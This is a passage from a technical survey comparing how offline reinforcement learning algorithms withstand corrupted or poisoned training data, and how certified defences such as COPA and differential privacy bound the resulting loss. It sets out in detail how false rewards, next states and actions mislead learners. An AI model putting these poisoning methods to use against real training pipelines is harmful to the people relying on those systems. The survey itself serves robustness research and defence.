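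For TD3+BC, let steering run from −1 to 1, with the road at 0.5 and the track at −0.5. Two thirds of the recorded actions at the junction are road, so the cloning term, the average squared distance from the recorded actions, is 0.33 for a policy that takes the road and 0.67 for one that takes the track. The average value in the dataset is 1.92, so λ = 1.30, and the track's 0.2 lead in value becomes 0.26 when multiplied by λ. This is less than the 0.33 difference in the cloning term, so TD3+BC still favors the road over the track. However, the cloning term is smallest at the average recorded steering of 0.17, which could point into the field.

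Moving a distance d away from a recorded action improves the training objective only if the estimated value rises by more than d²/2.5 times the average absolute value. That threshold is 10% of the average for d = 0.5 and 160% for d = 2, the full range of one action. A false gain above 160% therefore outweighs the cloning term at any distance along that action. Multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change these percentages, because λ adjusts. CQL's α does not adjust, so the same penalty is relatively stronger when rewards are smaller.

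IQL responds gradually. With β = 3, it takes the road with probability 0.96 on the clean data and 0.52 after the change. The road has twice as many tuples as the track, so the track becomes more likely only when its estimated value exceeds the road's by more than (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.23.

| Learner | Choice with one track reward of 21 | Altered reward needed to make the track preferred | Rise in the value of a state that leads to the junction |
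|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Track | 17 | 0.18 |
| IQL (β = 3, τ = 0.7) | Road, 52% of the time | 21.6 | 0.22 |
| TD3+BC | Road | 22.2 | 0 |
| CQL (α = 1) | Road | 32 | 0.15 |

The order depends on the settings, so it isn't a ranking of the algorithms. The last column shows whether the error spreads. TD3+BC's policy still takes the road, so the algorithm passes back the road's value. IQL passes back v, a weighted compromise between the values of both recorded actions, so v rises even while the road remains the more likely choice.

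In a robot dataset, a state-action pair rarely appears twice, so a flexible network may fit the altered sample almost exactly instead of averaging it with 19 unaltered ones. IQL's weight then matters more. With β = 3, a false advantage of 0.5 multiplies a sample's weight by 4.5, an advantage of 1 by 20, and an advantage of 1.54 by 100, the cap in common implementations. Among 1,000 similar samples of weight 1, one sample at the cap supplies 9% of the total weight. With β = 0.3, an advantage of 1 raises the weight by only 35%. When Li and colleagues tuned IQL by choosing between these two values of β, they selected 0.3 for 5 of the 15 D4RL datasets with true rewards and for 12 of the 15 with negated rewards, as one would expect if weaker weighting limits the damage from false rewards.

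For the Decision Transformer, the inflated reward adds 20 to the return-to-go at that step and every earlier step of the same trajectory, and leaves other trajectories unchanged. The effect on the policy depends on the return the user requests. The cart's data contain 60 trips, 40 by the road with an undiscounted return of 2 and 20 by the track. A request for 2 leads to the road, but a request for 21, the highest recorded return, leads to the track. Li and colleagues drew the requested return at random from the top 10% of recorded returns. Here the top 10% would be the altered trip and five road trips, so one run in six would request 21. Requesting a typical good return instead of an extreme one avoids the problem, unless the attacker alters many trajectories.

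### One false next state

Now suppose the rewards are genuine, but one track tuple falsely records the cart as arriving at the bridge. That tuple's target rises from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, but the track's average target rises only to 1.09. The effect of a false next state is limited in this way as long as that state's value is known.

The limit disappears if the false state resembles nothing in the data. A network that outputs 20 for that state produces a target of 19 and an average of 1.9, which is high enough for the track to be chosen under plain averaging. Unlike the error from an altered reward, this error changes as the network changes, and it can reinforce itself. If half of the track tuples show the cart back at the junction, the track's value becomes 1 + 0.45 times the junction's value, which settles at 1.82. The track then looks better than the road because the trip seems to continue.

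None of the three value-based learners has a direct defence when corruption replaces a next state with an unfamiliar one. CQL's penalty and TD3+BC's cloning term apply only at recorded states, so neither constrains the action or value at the false next state. IQL avoids evaluating unseen actions, but it still evaluates v(s′). On clean data, v has been fitted at most next states because they also appear as the starting state of another tuple, but it has not been fitted at the unfamiliar one.

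The Decision Transformer doesn't use the next-state entry, so a false state can affect it only by appearing in the recorded sequence, where it becomes part of the input for nearby predictions. In the runs by Li and colleagues, each input covered 20 steps, so one false state could affect 20 predictions during training, and the error would spread no further.

### A comparison across four kinds of corruption

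Yang and colleagues used D4RL's medium-replay datasets for the three running robots and corrupted one kind of entry in 30% of the tuples. For random corruption, they added noise. For adversarial corruption, they used trained value functions to find harmful changes, except for rewards, where they flipped the sign. They trained each algorithm with four seeds and tested it in the clean environment.

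The algorithms include EDAC and MSG, the two ensemble methods that Ye and colleagues also tested. They also include SQL, which learns its policy by weighted imitation, as IQL does. Robust IQL is the study's own modification of IQL. The scores below are averages over the three robots.

| Corruption | Cloning | CQL | IQL | SQL | EDAC | MSG | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, random | 21.5 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 39.4 |
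| States, adversarial | 22.9 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 6.1 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 52.2 |
| Actions, random | 25.7 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 77.1 | 38.3 | 72.7 |
| Actions, adversarial | 11.6 | 19.0 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 33.4 | 21.9 | 53.8 |
| Rewards, random | 23.8 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 42.6 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 70.5 |
| Rewards, adversarial | 23.8 | 38.3 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 26.6 | 65.0 |
| Next states, random | 23.8 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 25.0 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 57.6 |
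| Next states, adversarial | 23.8 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 54.0 |

Behavioural cloning scores the same in all four rows for corrupted rewards and next states because it uses neither. It lost only 0.4% on average under random corruption, but its score was already low on clean data because imitating everything in these mixed datasets gives a poor policy.

IQL did better than CQL on average and in 19 of the 24 combinations of robot and corruption, but its advantage was uneven. With random changes to rewards, the two scored nearly the same. With adversarial changes to states, CQL scored higher on Hopper (78.0 against 32.8) and Walker2d (61.8 against 37.7). With adversarial changes to rewards, much of IQL's lead came from HalfCheetah, where IQL scored 42.6 and CQL scored −1.7.

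False next states did the most damage, as the training rules suggest they might. IQL scored 1.3 on Hopper under both versions and −0.1 on Walker2d under the adversarial one. EDAC shows that performance under one kind of corruption is a poor guide to performance under another. It had the highest average of all seven learners when the actions were noisy, but it lost almost all of its performance when the states or next states were noisy.

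Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resilience mainly to its supervised policy learning, and their tests of individual components suggest that this matters more than the way IQL fits v. But weighted imitation can't be sufficient by itself, because SQL also uses it and closely matched IQL only when actions were corrupted. When states were corrupted, SQL scored 3.3 and 6.1, compared with 33.5 and 34.4 for IQL.

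Another test on Walker2d varied the share of randomly corrupted tuples from 0 to 50%. Corrupting the states, rewards or next states in just 10% of tuples badly hurt EDAC and MSG.

### The theorem on IQL

Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much corruption can lower IQL's return compared with IQL trained on clean data. For β = 1, it is

$$J(\pi_{\text{clean}})-J(\pi_{\text{corrupt}})\le\frac{\sqrt{2C}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\sqrt{k_1}+\sqrt{k_2}\big)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\zeta}{N}}.$$

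R_max is the largest absolute reward, N is the number of tuples, and C is a limit on two concentrability coefficients. One coefficient measures how well the clean data cover the policy that IQL tries to imitate on clean data, and the other measures how well the corrupted data cover the policy it tries to imitate on corrupted data. k₁ and k₂ measure IQL's error in imitating these two policies, and they usually shrink as the dataset grows.

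The total corruption ζ is a sum over tuples. A change to the reward or next state contributes twice the largest shift it can cause in the one-step target under any possible value function. Changes to states and actions contribute the logarithm of the largest ratio by which they raise or lower an action's share in that state. Cutting an action's share from 50% to 0.5% gives a ratio of 100 and a logarithm of only 4.6, but removing the action completely makes both infinite.

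Suppose N is a million, γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, coverage is as good as possible (C = 1), and imitation is perfect. Then no policy can lose more than 100. Changing a reward from 1 to 0 adds 2 to ζ, so 13 such changes give a bound of 102, which is already above the maximum possible loss. A single false next state can add nearly 200 to ζ, which on its own gives a bound of about 280. At the 30% corruption rate used in the experiments, changing rewards from 1 to 0 would give a bound above 15,000.

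Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL is robust as long as the cumulative corruption ζ grows more slowly than the dataset size N. An attacker who corrupts a fixed fraction ε of the data, such as 30%, violates this condition because ζ then grows in proportion to N. IQL's good scores under reward corruption therefore don't follow from the theorem.

Two assumptions further separate the result from IQL in practice. The analysis takes the optimal value function as given, so corruption enters only through the latest one-step target and can't build up through repeated value updates, which is how false next states seem to cause much of their damage. (This assumption is justified separately.) The definition of ζ also compares action shares state by state. In a robot dataset, each state typically appears once, so every action except the recorded one has a share of zero and the ratio is infinite even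 without an attack. Taken literally, the theorem requires a finite set of states and actions, with many samples per state.

### What Robust IQL changes

To find out why corrupted next states are so harmful, Yang and colleagues examined IQL's targets, r + γv(s′), after three million training steps. Corrupted rewards hardly changed the distribution of these targets, but corrupted next states made extreme values much more common, giving the distribution heavy tails. Heavier tails generally went with lower returns.

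Robust IQL replaces the squared error with the Huber loss when fitting Q. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold and linear beyond it, so a sample's influence stops growing with its distance from the estimate once it passes the threshold. For the 19 track rewards of 1 and the single reward of 21, least squares gives an estimate of 2, while the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives 1.05, and the choice between road and track is no longer close.

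According to the accompanying lemma, the Huber fit converges to the correct target when the errors average to zero and have a finite moment of order 1 + ν. With ν = 0.5, the fit's error shrinks as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of samples, so it is 0.01 for a million samples, ignoring constants. The zero-average condition is more realistic for accidental noise than for an attack, because an attacker can push all the errors in the same direction.

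Another change concerns how IQL combines its Q networks. The standard implementation trains two and uses the lower estimate. This helped against most kinds of corruption, probably because the networks disagree more about altered samples and the lower estimate reduces those samples' influence, but it hurt performance when the next states were false. If the correct value is 100 and the networks estimate 160 and 40, the average is correct but the minimum is 60 too low, and training passes this error on to earlier states. In the Hopper runs, the estimates kept falling to extreme negative values, and a version with only one network did better.

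Robust IQL trains a larger ensemble and uses a low quantile of its estimates instead of the minimum. If five networks estimate a clean sample's value at 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16, and an altered sample's at 2, 9, 13, 18 and 23, both averages are 13. The second-lowest estimates are 12 and 9, so using them reduces the altered sample's value more. The minimum would give 10 and 2, a much harsher penalty. Offline learning usually uses uncertainty to penalize actions outside the data, but Robust IQL also uses it to penalize suspicious samples inside the data.

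The remaining change rescales every state variable to the same mean and spread. Earlier work found little benefit from this on clean data, but it helped IQL under each kind of corruption.

Together, these changes raised the average score from 43.6 to 60.0 under random corruption and from 33.1 to 56.2 under adversarial corruption. Most of the gain came in tests with corrupted next states. When Yang and colleagues corrupted all four entries independently at a rate of 20%, so that about 59% of tuples had at least one false entry, removing the Huber loss hurt Robust IQL more than removing either of the other changes. Robust IQL remained most vulnerable to corrupted states as the corruption rate increased. It still has no certificate, and none of these attacks targeted its defences. Some results also vary a lot between seeds, such as the score of 65.7 ± 21.1 on Hopper with adversarially corrupted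 next states.

### False actions turn the safeguards around

The mechanisms that limit the effect of a false reward can help an attacker who replaces actions. Suppose a recorded action has an advantage of 1, and an attacker replaces it with a bad action but leaves the reward and next state unchanged. The dataset now pairs the bad action with the good outcome. IQL imitates the bad action with a weight of 20, TD3+BC's cloning term pulls the policy towards it, and CQL's penalty raises its value because it appears in the data. BCQ learns to propose it, and the Decision Transformer associates it with a high return.

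The action-replacement attack by He and colleagues fits this account. Their full results cover two learners per robot.

| Robot and learner | Clean | Random choice of actions | Important actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, BCQ | 86.7 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| HalfCheetah, CQL | 92.8 | 43.4 | 18.7 |
| Hopper, CQL | 106.8 | 31.5 | 23.4 |
| Hopper, IQL | 97.4 | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 109.9 | 62.4 | 25.7 |
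| Walker2d, Decision Transformer | 107.7 | 53.7 | 27.6 |

When the attack targeted important actions, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. The two learners on each robot ended within 5 points of each other, about the same as the reported variation between runs. With random selection, CQL did much better than BCQ on HalfCheetah, but BCQ did better when the attack was more selective. The Decision Transformer results also show that avoiding value updates does not protect a model when the attacker changes the actions it learns to predict.

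These results are hard to combine with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that IQL outperformed CQL in all six tests with corrupted actions. He and colleagues tested both algorithms on only one robot, Hopper. There, IQL led by 0.8 points in the two settings above but fell behind CQL under two of the three other ways of choosing actions. They don't state what share of the actions they replaced, so we can't tell whether the attacks in the two studies were equally strong.

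### Four learners on the same poisoned rewards

Xu and colleagues trained TD3+BC, CQL, AWAC and ReBRAC (a later method in the style of TD3+BC) on the same poisoned copy of Hopper's medium-expert data. The policy contrast attack lowered the scores of all four, but AWAC did much better than the rest. Because of this difference, Xu and colleagues suggest using the attack to test robustness.

AWAC, like IQL, learns by weighted imitation, so its result is consistent with the idea that weighted imitation limits the damage from false rewards. But the result comes from a single dataset, and IQL was not among the four algorithms tested. AWAC also lost most of its return when Zhou and colleagues changed states and actions instead of rewards.

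Weighted imitation doesn't protect a learner from every reward attack either. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, IQL's score fell from 44.3 to 37.8 under the policy contrast attack, but to 1.7 under an attack that Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning as a baseline. A learner's apparent robustness may therefore depend on which attack is used to test it.

### Conflicting results for CQL

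The results of two studies conflict on how CQL performs on Walker2d's medium data when the rewards are wrong. Li and colleagues write that CQL with wrong rewards almost completely fails on all Walker2d datasets, but when Xu and colleagues inverted every reward in the medium data, CQL still scored 67.7. The claim about all datasets is also too broad, because CQL scored about 108 on Walker2d's expert data with each kind of false reward.

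| CQL on Walker2d medium | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score with true rewards | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Score with every reward negated | 14.5 | 67.7 |
| Code | A standalone public implementation | The CORL library |
| Terminal transitions | Removed when rewards are false | Not stated |
| Penalty weight α | Best of four values by true performance (10) | Not stated |
| Training runs | 10 | 5 |

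The matching scores on clean data suggest that both implementations work. Terminal transitions may explain the difference, since removing them ruined CQL even with the true rewards, shortening its episodes from 991 steps to 130. But if Xu and colleagues kept these transitions, the inverted rewards may also have encouraged early falls, which would have lowered their score. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

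Differences in tuning and architecture look less likely to explain the gap. Li and colleagues tuned using true performance, which should have raised their score. They also repeated the runs with a larger network and a different policy distribution, and CQL scored 13.3, so that change of architecture doesn't account for the gap. But their results vary widely. The standard error of 7.4 over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 23 points, while Xu and colleagues report a spread of 2.0. Training both implementations with and without terminal transitions, at the same α, would probably identify the cause.

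The problem occurs in more than one dataset. The adversarial reward corruption that Yang and colleagues used is essentially the same as Xu and colleagues' random inversion, so several results overlap.

| Learner and dataset | Share of rewards negated | Xu and colleagues | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, HalfCheetah medium-replay | 30% | 43.5 | 42.6 (Yang and colleagues) |
| IQL, Walker2d medium-replay | 30% | 78.7 | 73.5 (Yang and colleagues) |
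| CQL, Hopper medium-replay | 30% | 25.1 | 49.6 (Yang and colleagues) |
| IQL, HalfCheetah medium-replay | 100% | 1.1 | 18.1 (Li and colleagues) |
| IQL, Walker2d medium-replay | 100% | −0.2 | 0.2 (Li and colleagues) |
| CQL, Hopper medium-replay | 100% | 0.7 | 5.8 (Li and colleagues) |
| CQL, Walker2d medium | 100% | 67.7 | 14.5 (Li and colleagues) |

When 30% of the rewards are negated, IQL's scores in the two studies agree to within about 5 points, but CQL's differ by 24. The formal definition by Xu and colleagues draws tuples with replacement, so it negates only about 26% of the rewards, which makes CQL's lower score in their test harder to explain. HalfCheetah has no terminal transitions, so they can't explain the 17-point difference for IQL on that task. Tuning may explain it, because Li and colleagues selected the best of four settings.

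On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, CQL scored −1.7 when Yang and colleagues negated 30% of the rewards, but 32.4 when Li and colleagues negated all of them. Li and colleagues' best penalty weight was 100 for the negated rewards, compared with 0.1 for the true ones. With a weight of 100, CQL probably behaved almost like imitation, and its score was close to behavioural cloning's 35.9. Implementations of CQL can therefore respond very differently to the same attack, and a ranking that doesn't specify the penalty weight may not carry over from one to another.

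### Which rankings repeat

IQL was more robust than CQL in most of the tests by Yang and colleagues, and it also did better at the strongest setting on Walker2d in the study by Qiu and Li. It had no such advantage when rewards were fully negated. Across the 15 datasets that Li and colleagues used, IQL scored higher on seven, CQL scored higher on seven, and they tied on one.

EDAC's results are more consistent. In experiments by both Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, random rewards ruined its performance on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah, and false next states ruined its performance on HalfCheetah. The two groups share authors, so the replication is only partly independent.

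The table summarizes the tests that changed one kind of entry at a time, so it leaves out the attack by Zhou and colleagues, which changed states and actions together. "Repeated" marks a pattern that appears in at least two papers, and a dash marks a combination that none of these tests covered.

| Learner | Rewards | Actions | States | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Conflicting scores across papers | Behind IQL in one paper, about level in another | Ahead of IQL under adversarial changes, behind under random ones | Near-total failure on Hopper and Walker2d |
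| IQL | Repeated: small loss on HalfCheetah and Walker2d when 30% are negated | Large loss under targeted changes | Behind Robust IQL, ahead of SQL | Near-total failure on Hopper |
| TD3+BC | Moderate loss under policy contrast, severe when all are negated | – | – | – |
| Decision Transformer | Little change on most datasets when all are negated | Severe loss, about level with IQL | – | – |
| BCQ | – | Severe loss, order against CQL depends on the attack | – | – |
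| AWAC | Best of four on one dataset | – | – | – |
| EDAC | Repeated: fails on Hopper, not on HalfCheetah, under random changes | Best of seven under random changes | Near-total failure under random changes | Repeated: near-total failure on HalfCheetah |
| Robust IQL | Best average of seven | Best average under adversarial changes | Best average of seven | Best average of seven, by a wide margin |

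## Certificates that bound the loss from poisoning

Robust IQL kept more of its return than the other learners that Yang and colleagues tested, but an untried attack might still defeat it. A certificate also covers untried attacks, as long as they stay within a stated budget. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced *COPA*, which they describe as the first framework for certifying offline reinforcement learning against poisoning. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who studied attacks on several agents.) Zhang and colleagues had already proved bounds on the loss, but only for linear environments and with unspecified constants, whereas COPA computes a numerical bound for a trained neural network.

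### How a vote limits the attacker

COPA splits the recorded trajectories into u parts, trains a separate policy on each part, and lets these subpolicies vote on the action in every state. A hash function assigns each trajectory to a part using only the trajectory's contents. For video games, it adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by u. Adding or removing a trajectory therefore changes only one part, and the other subpolicies stay the same if training is deterministic. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

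The proof assumes that a single bad trajectory gives the attacker full control of a subpolicy. Each change can then move one vote from the winning action a to a rival a′, which shrinks the lead by two. The action is safe for up to

$$K=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-\max_{a'\neq a}\big(n_{a'}+\mathbf 1[a'\text{ wins ties against }a]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where n_a is the number of votes for a, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. This number is the certified radius.

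Suppose 50 subpolicies control a car approaching a pedestrian, and 31 vote to brake, 15 to steer and 4 to accelerate. Ties go to the action listed first. The radius is (31 − 15)/2 = 8. After eight changes, braking and steering could be tied at 23 votes each, and the car would still brake. A ninth change could make it steer, by 24 votes to 22. If the attacker replaces trajectories instead of adding them, the certificate covers only four replacements.

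This argument applies to any training algorithm whose policies choose from a finite list of actions, and it needs no assumption about slack, coverage or the form of the environment. Wu and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the algorithm, because there is at least one algorithm for which K + 1 changes alter the action. With a real algorithm, one bad trajectory among thousands would rarely give an attacker full control of a subpolicy, so it probably takes more changes to alter the vote's result than the certificate covers.

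However, the number of subpolicies keeps the radius small. Even a unanimous vote of 50 subpolicies gives a radius of only 25, however large the dataset. The dataset for the game Freeway had 121,892 trajectories, so 25 changes amount to about 0.02% of it. Using more subpolicies raises the maximum radius but leaves each one with less data.

### Using votes from earlier states

Some states have a small radius because the subpolicies disagree about which action to take. Wu and colleagues try to protect these states by also counting votes from the states just before them. In their example, six subpolicies are split three to three between two actions, so corrupting one subpolicy can change the result. Over the last seven states, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6. One corrupted subpolicy can shift that lead by at most 14, by switching all seven of its votes. The lead of 30 therefore survives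 two corrupted subpolicies but not three.

This works if the right action rarely changes from one step to the next. In Freeway, the player mostly keeps moving forward across a road. In Breakout, the player often has to reverse the paddle to catch a ball, and in the driving simulator Highway, the traffic changes quickly. The table shows results for DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm that learns action values with a neural network. All returns are for clean data.

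| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of one policy trained on all the data | 12.0 | 97.6 | 28.9 |
| Return of 50 subpolicies, votes from the current state | 11.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 |
| Return of 50 subpolicies, votes from the last four states | 11.7 | 15.0 | 13.4 |
| Average radius, current state | 16.8 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Average radius, last four states | 17.2 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

Counting earlier votes helped slightly on Freeway. On the other two tasks, it reduced the clean return by more than half and didn't increase the average radius. Breakout's returns varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 117 for the single policy, so it is uncertain how much splitting the data reduces the return there. Wu and colleagues also tested QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. These methods often had larger radii than DQN.

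### From single actions to a whole episode

A certified action can still be a bad one. If 40 of the 50 subpolicies vote to accelerate towards a pedestrian, that action is certified. Each certificate also applies to only one state, and a policy that keeps 99% of its actions under poisoning may still lose all its reward because of the other 1%.

To bound the return, COPA searches every course an episode could take under attack. At each state, it finds which actions an attacker with K changes could cause. In the car example, only braking is possible for K up to 8. Steering becomes possible at 9 and accelerating at 14. At that point, 14 subpolicies could switch from braking to accelerating, which would then win by 18 votes to 17. Suppose braking leads to a final return of 10, steering to 6 and accelerating to 0, and no later choice is vulnerable. The certified return is then 10 for up to 8 changes,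 6 for 9 to 13, and 0 from 14 onwards.

The search assumes that the starting state is fixed and that each action always has the same result. It also grows very quickly with the length of the episode, so Wu and colleagues certified only 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and 30 of Highway. The policies earn little in such short games. DQN's certified return was 4 on Freeway and 2 on Breakout even with no poisoning.

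### Differential privacy as a certificate

Votes on a finite list of actions don't suit a robot with continuous actions. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a return certificate that works with continuous actions and random environments. It relies on differential privacy, a method for training on sensitive records without revealing much about any one of them. The method limits how much any one record can affect the result, so it also limits how much an attacker can change the result by forging a record.

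A randomized training algorithm 𝓜 is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible policies,

$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\eta}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in S]+\omega.$$

The privacy budget η limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and ω allows a small additional difference. With η = 0.1 and ω = 0, an outcome with a 50% probability on one dataset has a probability of at least 45% on any dataset that differs by one record.

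For each update, the algorithm draws a random batch, limits the size of each record's gradient (the direction and size of the change it would make to the network's weights), and adds random noise. With 2 million transitions and batches of about 32, each transition takes part in only about one update in 62,500. When a record is a whole trajectory rather than a single transition, the algorithm limits the total update that the trajectory contributes.

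### From privacy to a minimum return

Suppose returns lie between 0 and J_max. A policy's expected return equals the area under the curve of probabilities that the return exceeds each level t:

$$J=\int_0^{J_{\max}}\Pr[\text{return}>t]\,dt.$$

Privacy limits how far each of these probabilities can fall when an attacker alters the data. If η and ω now describe the combined effect of r altered records, adding up the limits gives

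$$J_{\text{poisoned}}\ \ge\ e^{-\eta}\,\big(J_{\text{clean}}-\omega J_{\max}\big).$$

With J_clean = 80, J_max = 100, η = 0.5 and ω = 0.01, the poisoned return is at least 0.607 × 79 ≈ 47.9. This bound holds however the attacker changes the states, actions, rewards and next states, because the proof doesn't depend on what the altered records contain.

The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of altered records grows. If ω = 0 and one record has a budget of 0.01, then r records have a budget of 0.01r. The minimum return then falls to half after about 69 changes and to a quarter after about 139. Guaranteeing half of the return when an attacker alters 1% of 2 million transitions would require a budget of only 0.000035 per transition.

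Liu and colleagues get better results with Rényi differential privacy, which measures the overall difference between the two distributions of policies. One can write its bound as

$$J_{\text{poisoned}}\ \ge\ e^{-\eta}\,J_{\text{clean}}\left(\frac{J_{\text{clean}}}{J_{\max}}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where α > 1 sets how strongly the measure weights large differences. With the same J_clean, J_max and η as before and α = 5, the minimum is 45.9. This is slightly lower than 47.9, but the same amount of noise usually gives a smaller η under this measure, and the user can choose the α that gives the highest minimum.

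The choice of proof can affect the radius more than the training does. For DQN on Freeway at the highest noise level, the average radius for an action was 102 trajectories under the Rényi version of the proof and 20 under the ordinary one. On Breakout, the averages were 16.9 and 0.08, respectively. A small radius may therefore be due only to a weak proof.

### The confidence level and what it covers

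The bound requires J_clean, which Liu and colleagues estimate by training 50 policies and running each for 10 episodes. For these 500 episodes and their confidence level of 99.9%, a standard inequality for estimating distributions gives a lower bound about 0.087 × J_max below the average return. If J_max = 100 and the average is 80, this lower bound is 71.3, and using it as J_clean reduces the certified minimum in the earlier example from 47.9 to 42.6.

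That inequality assumes independent samples, but 10 episodes from the same policy are all affected by how well its training run went. If the policies differ a lot, the real confidence is lower than 99.9%. Treating only the 50 training runs as independent would increase the amount subtracted to about 0.28 × J_max.

The guarantee also applies to the average over training runs. A certified minimum of 48 doesn't rule out that half of the poisoned runs earn 96 and the other half earn nothing. A user who trains and deploys a single policy therefore has no guarantee that it will earn at least 48.

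For tasks with finitely many actions, the 50 policies can also vote on the action, as in COPA. Because they are a random sample of all possible training runs, even a unanimous vote among three actions proves only that at least 85% of those runs would choose the winner, at the same confidence level. With a budget of 0.01 per record and ω = 0, this 85% bound is enough to certify the action against 87 altered records.

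### What the 7% figure covers

According to their abstract, Liu and colleagues guarantee that performance falls by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The 7% figure comes from the game Freeway, where the exact value is 7.17%, while the value for Breakout is 2.05%. They tested DQN and C51 on both games at three noise levels each, but don't state which combination produced these values. They repeat the 7% in their conference slides without naming the game.

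The percentages refer to whole trajectories. The Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70. When the attacker alters individual transitions, Liu and colleagues can certify the same return against about ten times as many changes. On Freeway, that would be roughly 700 out of 2 million transitions, or 0.035%. An attacker who changes one transition in each of 71 trajectories exceeds the 70-trajectory limit, even though more than 99.99% of the transitions are unaltered.

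The comparison with COPA also depends on the size of the datasets. COPA's figure of 0.008% presumably refers to the 121,892 trajectories that Wu and colleagues used, since 0.008% of 976 trajectories would be less than a tenth of one trajectory. The newer certificate would then tolerate about 70 changed trajectories and COPA about 10, a factor of 7 instead of 900. If the attacker replaces trajectories, the factor may be 14, because COPA counts each replacement as two changes. The newer certificate still has a clear advantage, particularly since it isn't limited to the first 400 steps, but most of the difference in percentages comes from using a dataset 125 times smaller.

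Liu and colleagues also report that their radii are about five times as large as COPA's. This holds for the largest radius on Freeway, where DQN reached 66 trajectories at the middle noise level and COPA reached 13. The average radius on Freeway was nearly six times as large (58.7 compared with 10.1), with almost the same clean return. On Breakout, where clean returns were also similar, the averages were 7.6 and 6.6, so the new method had little advantage in a typical state.

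### What the noise costs

More noise gives a stronger guarantee but a worse policy. The table shows returns on clean data, where no trajectories or transitions were altered. The noise levels are 1, 2 and 3 for Freeway and HalfCheetah, and 1, 1.5 and 2 for Breakout.

| Task and learner | No noise | Low | Middle | High | Loss at high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 20% |
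| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 29% |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 | 30% |
| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 270.4 | 102.7 | 74% |
| HalfCheetah, IQL | 96.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 | 14% |

This drop in reward occurs even if nobody attacks. It also affects what the 50% guarantee means. If the 50% refers to a private DQN policy that earns 16.0 on Freeway, the certified minimum is 8.0, which is 40% of what ordinary DQN earns on clean data.

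For DQN on Freeway, raising the noise from low to high tripled the average radius from 33 to 102 trajectories and reduced the return by only another 5%. On Breakout, the average radius rose from 3 to 17 trajectories, but DQN lost 27% of its return and C51 lost 72%. The return lost in exchange for a larger radius therefore depends heavily on the task and the learner.

### Certified minimums and measured returns

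Liu and colleagues also attacked their own defence on HalfCheetah, using IQL at the middle noise level. They replaced the rewards in 10% or 20% of the trajectories with random numbers or with their negatives, and averaged the returns over 150 runs. On clean data, this version scored 87.0.

| Attack | Trajectories altered | Average return | Lowest run | Certified minimum average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
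| Random rewards | 10% | 79.7 | 76.5 | 48.8 |
| Negated rewards | 10% | 68.5 | 61.3 | 48.8 |
| Random rewards | 20% | 75.9 | 72.0 | 23.2 |
| Negated rewards | 20% | 61.0 | 56.4 | 23.2 |

Here the task, learner and budget all match. The certificate held in all four tests, and even the worst individual run stayed above the certified average. On HalfCheetah at 10%, the certified minimum is 56% of the clean return, higher than the 7% in the abstract.

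Negating the rewards caused 48% of the loss the certificate allows at 10% poisoning, and 41% at 20%. The gap between the measured loss and the bound is much smaller than for Yang and colleagues' theorem on IQL, whose limit exceeded the largest possible loss after 13 altered rewards. The worst possible average at 20% lies between the certified 23 and the measured 61.

A better attack might well push the return below 61. Negating 20% of the rewards at random leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and the tests didn't include attackers who forge entire trajectories, which the certificate also covers. Wu and colleagues don't report returns under an actual attack, so there is no similar comparison for COPA.

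### Why the certificate doesn't transfer to ordinary algorithms

Unlike the IQL that Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues studied, the IQL in this test limits each trajectory's influence and adds noise to every update. The proof depends on both changes, so the certificate doesn't establish anything about ordinary IQL, which has neither. COPA's certificate likewise guarantees nothing about ordinary DQN. If a user trains DQN once on the whole dataset, there is only one vote, and the formula gives a radius of (1 − 0)/2, which rounds down to 0.

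The large losses that Zhou and colleagues measured don't contradict these certificates either. They attacked ordinary algorithms, and the 10,000 transitions they altered in each robot dataset could affect most of the trajectories. A private version of CQL might resist such an attack, but someone would have to train it, measure its clean return and calculate its budget. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this for CQL, TD3+BC, BCQ or ATAC.

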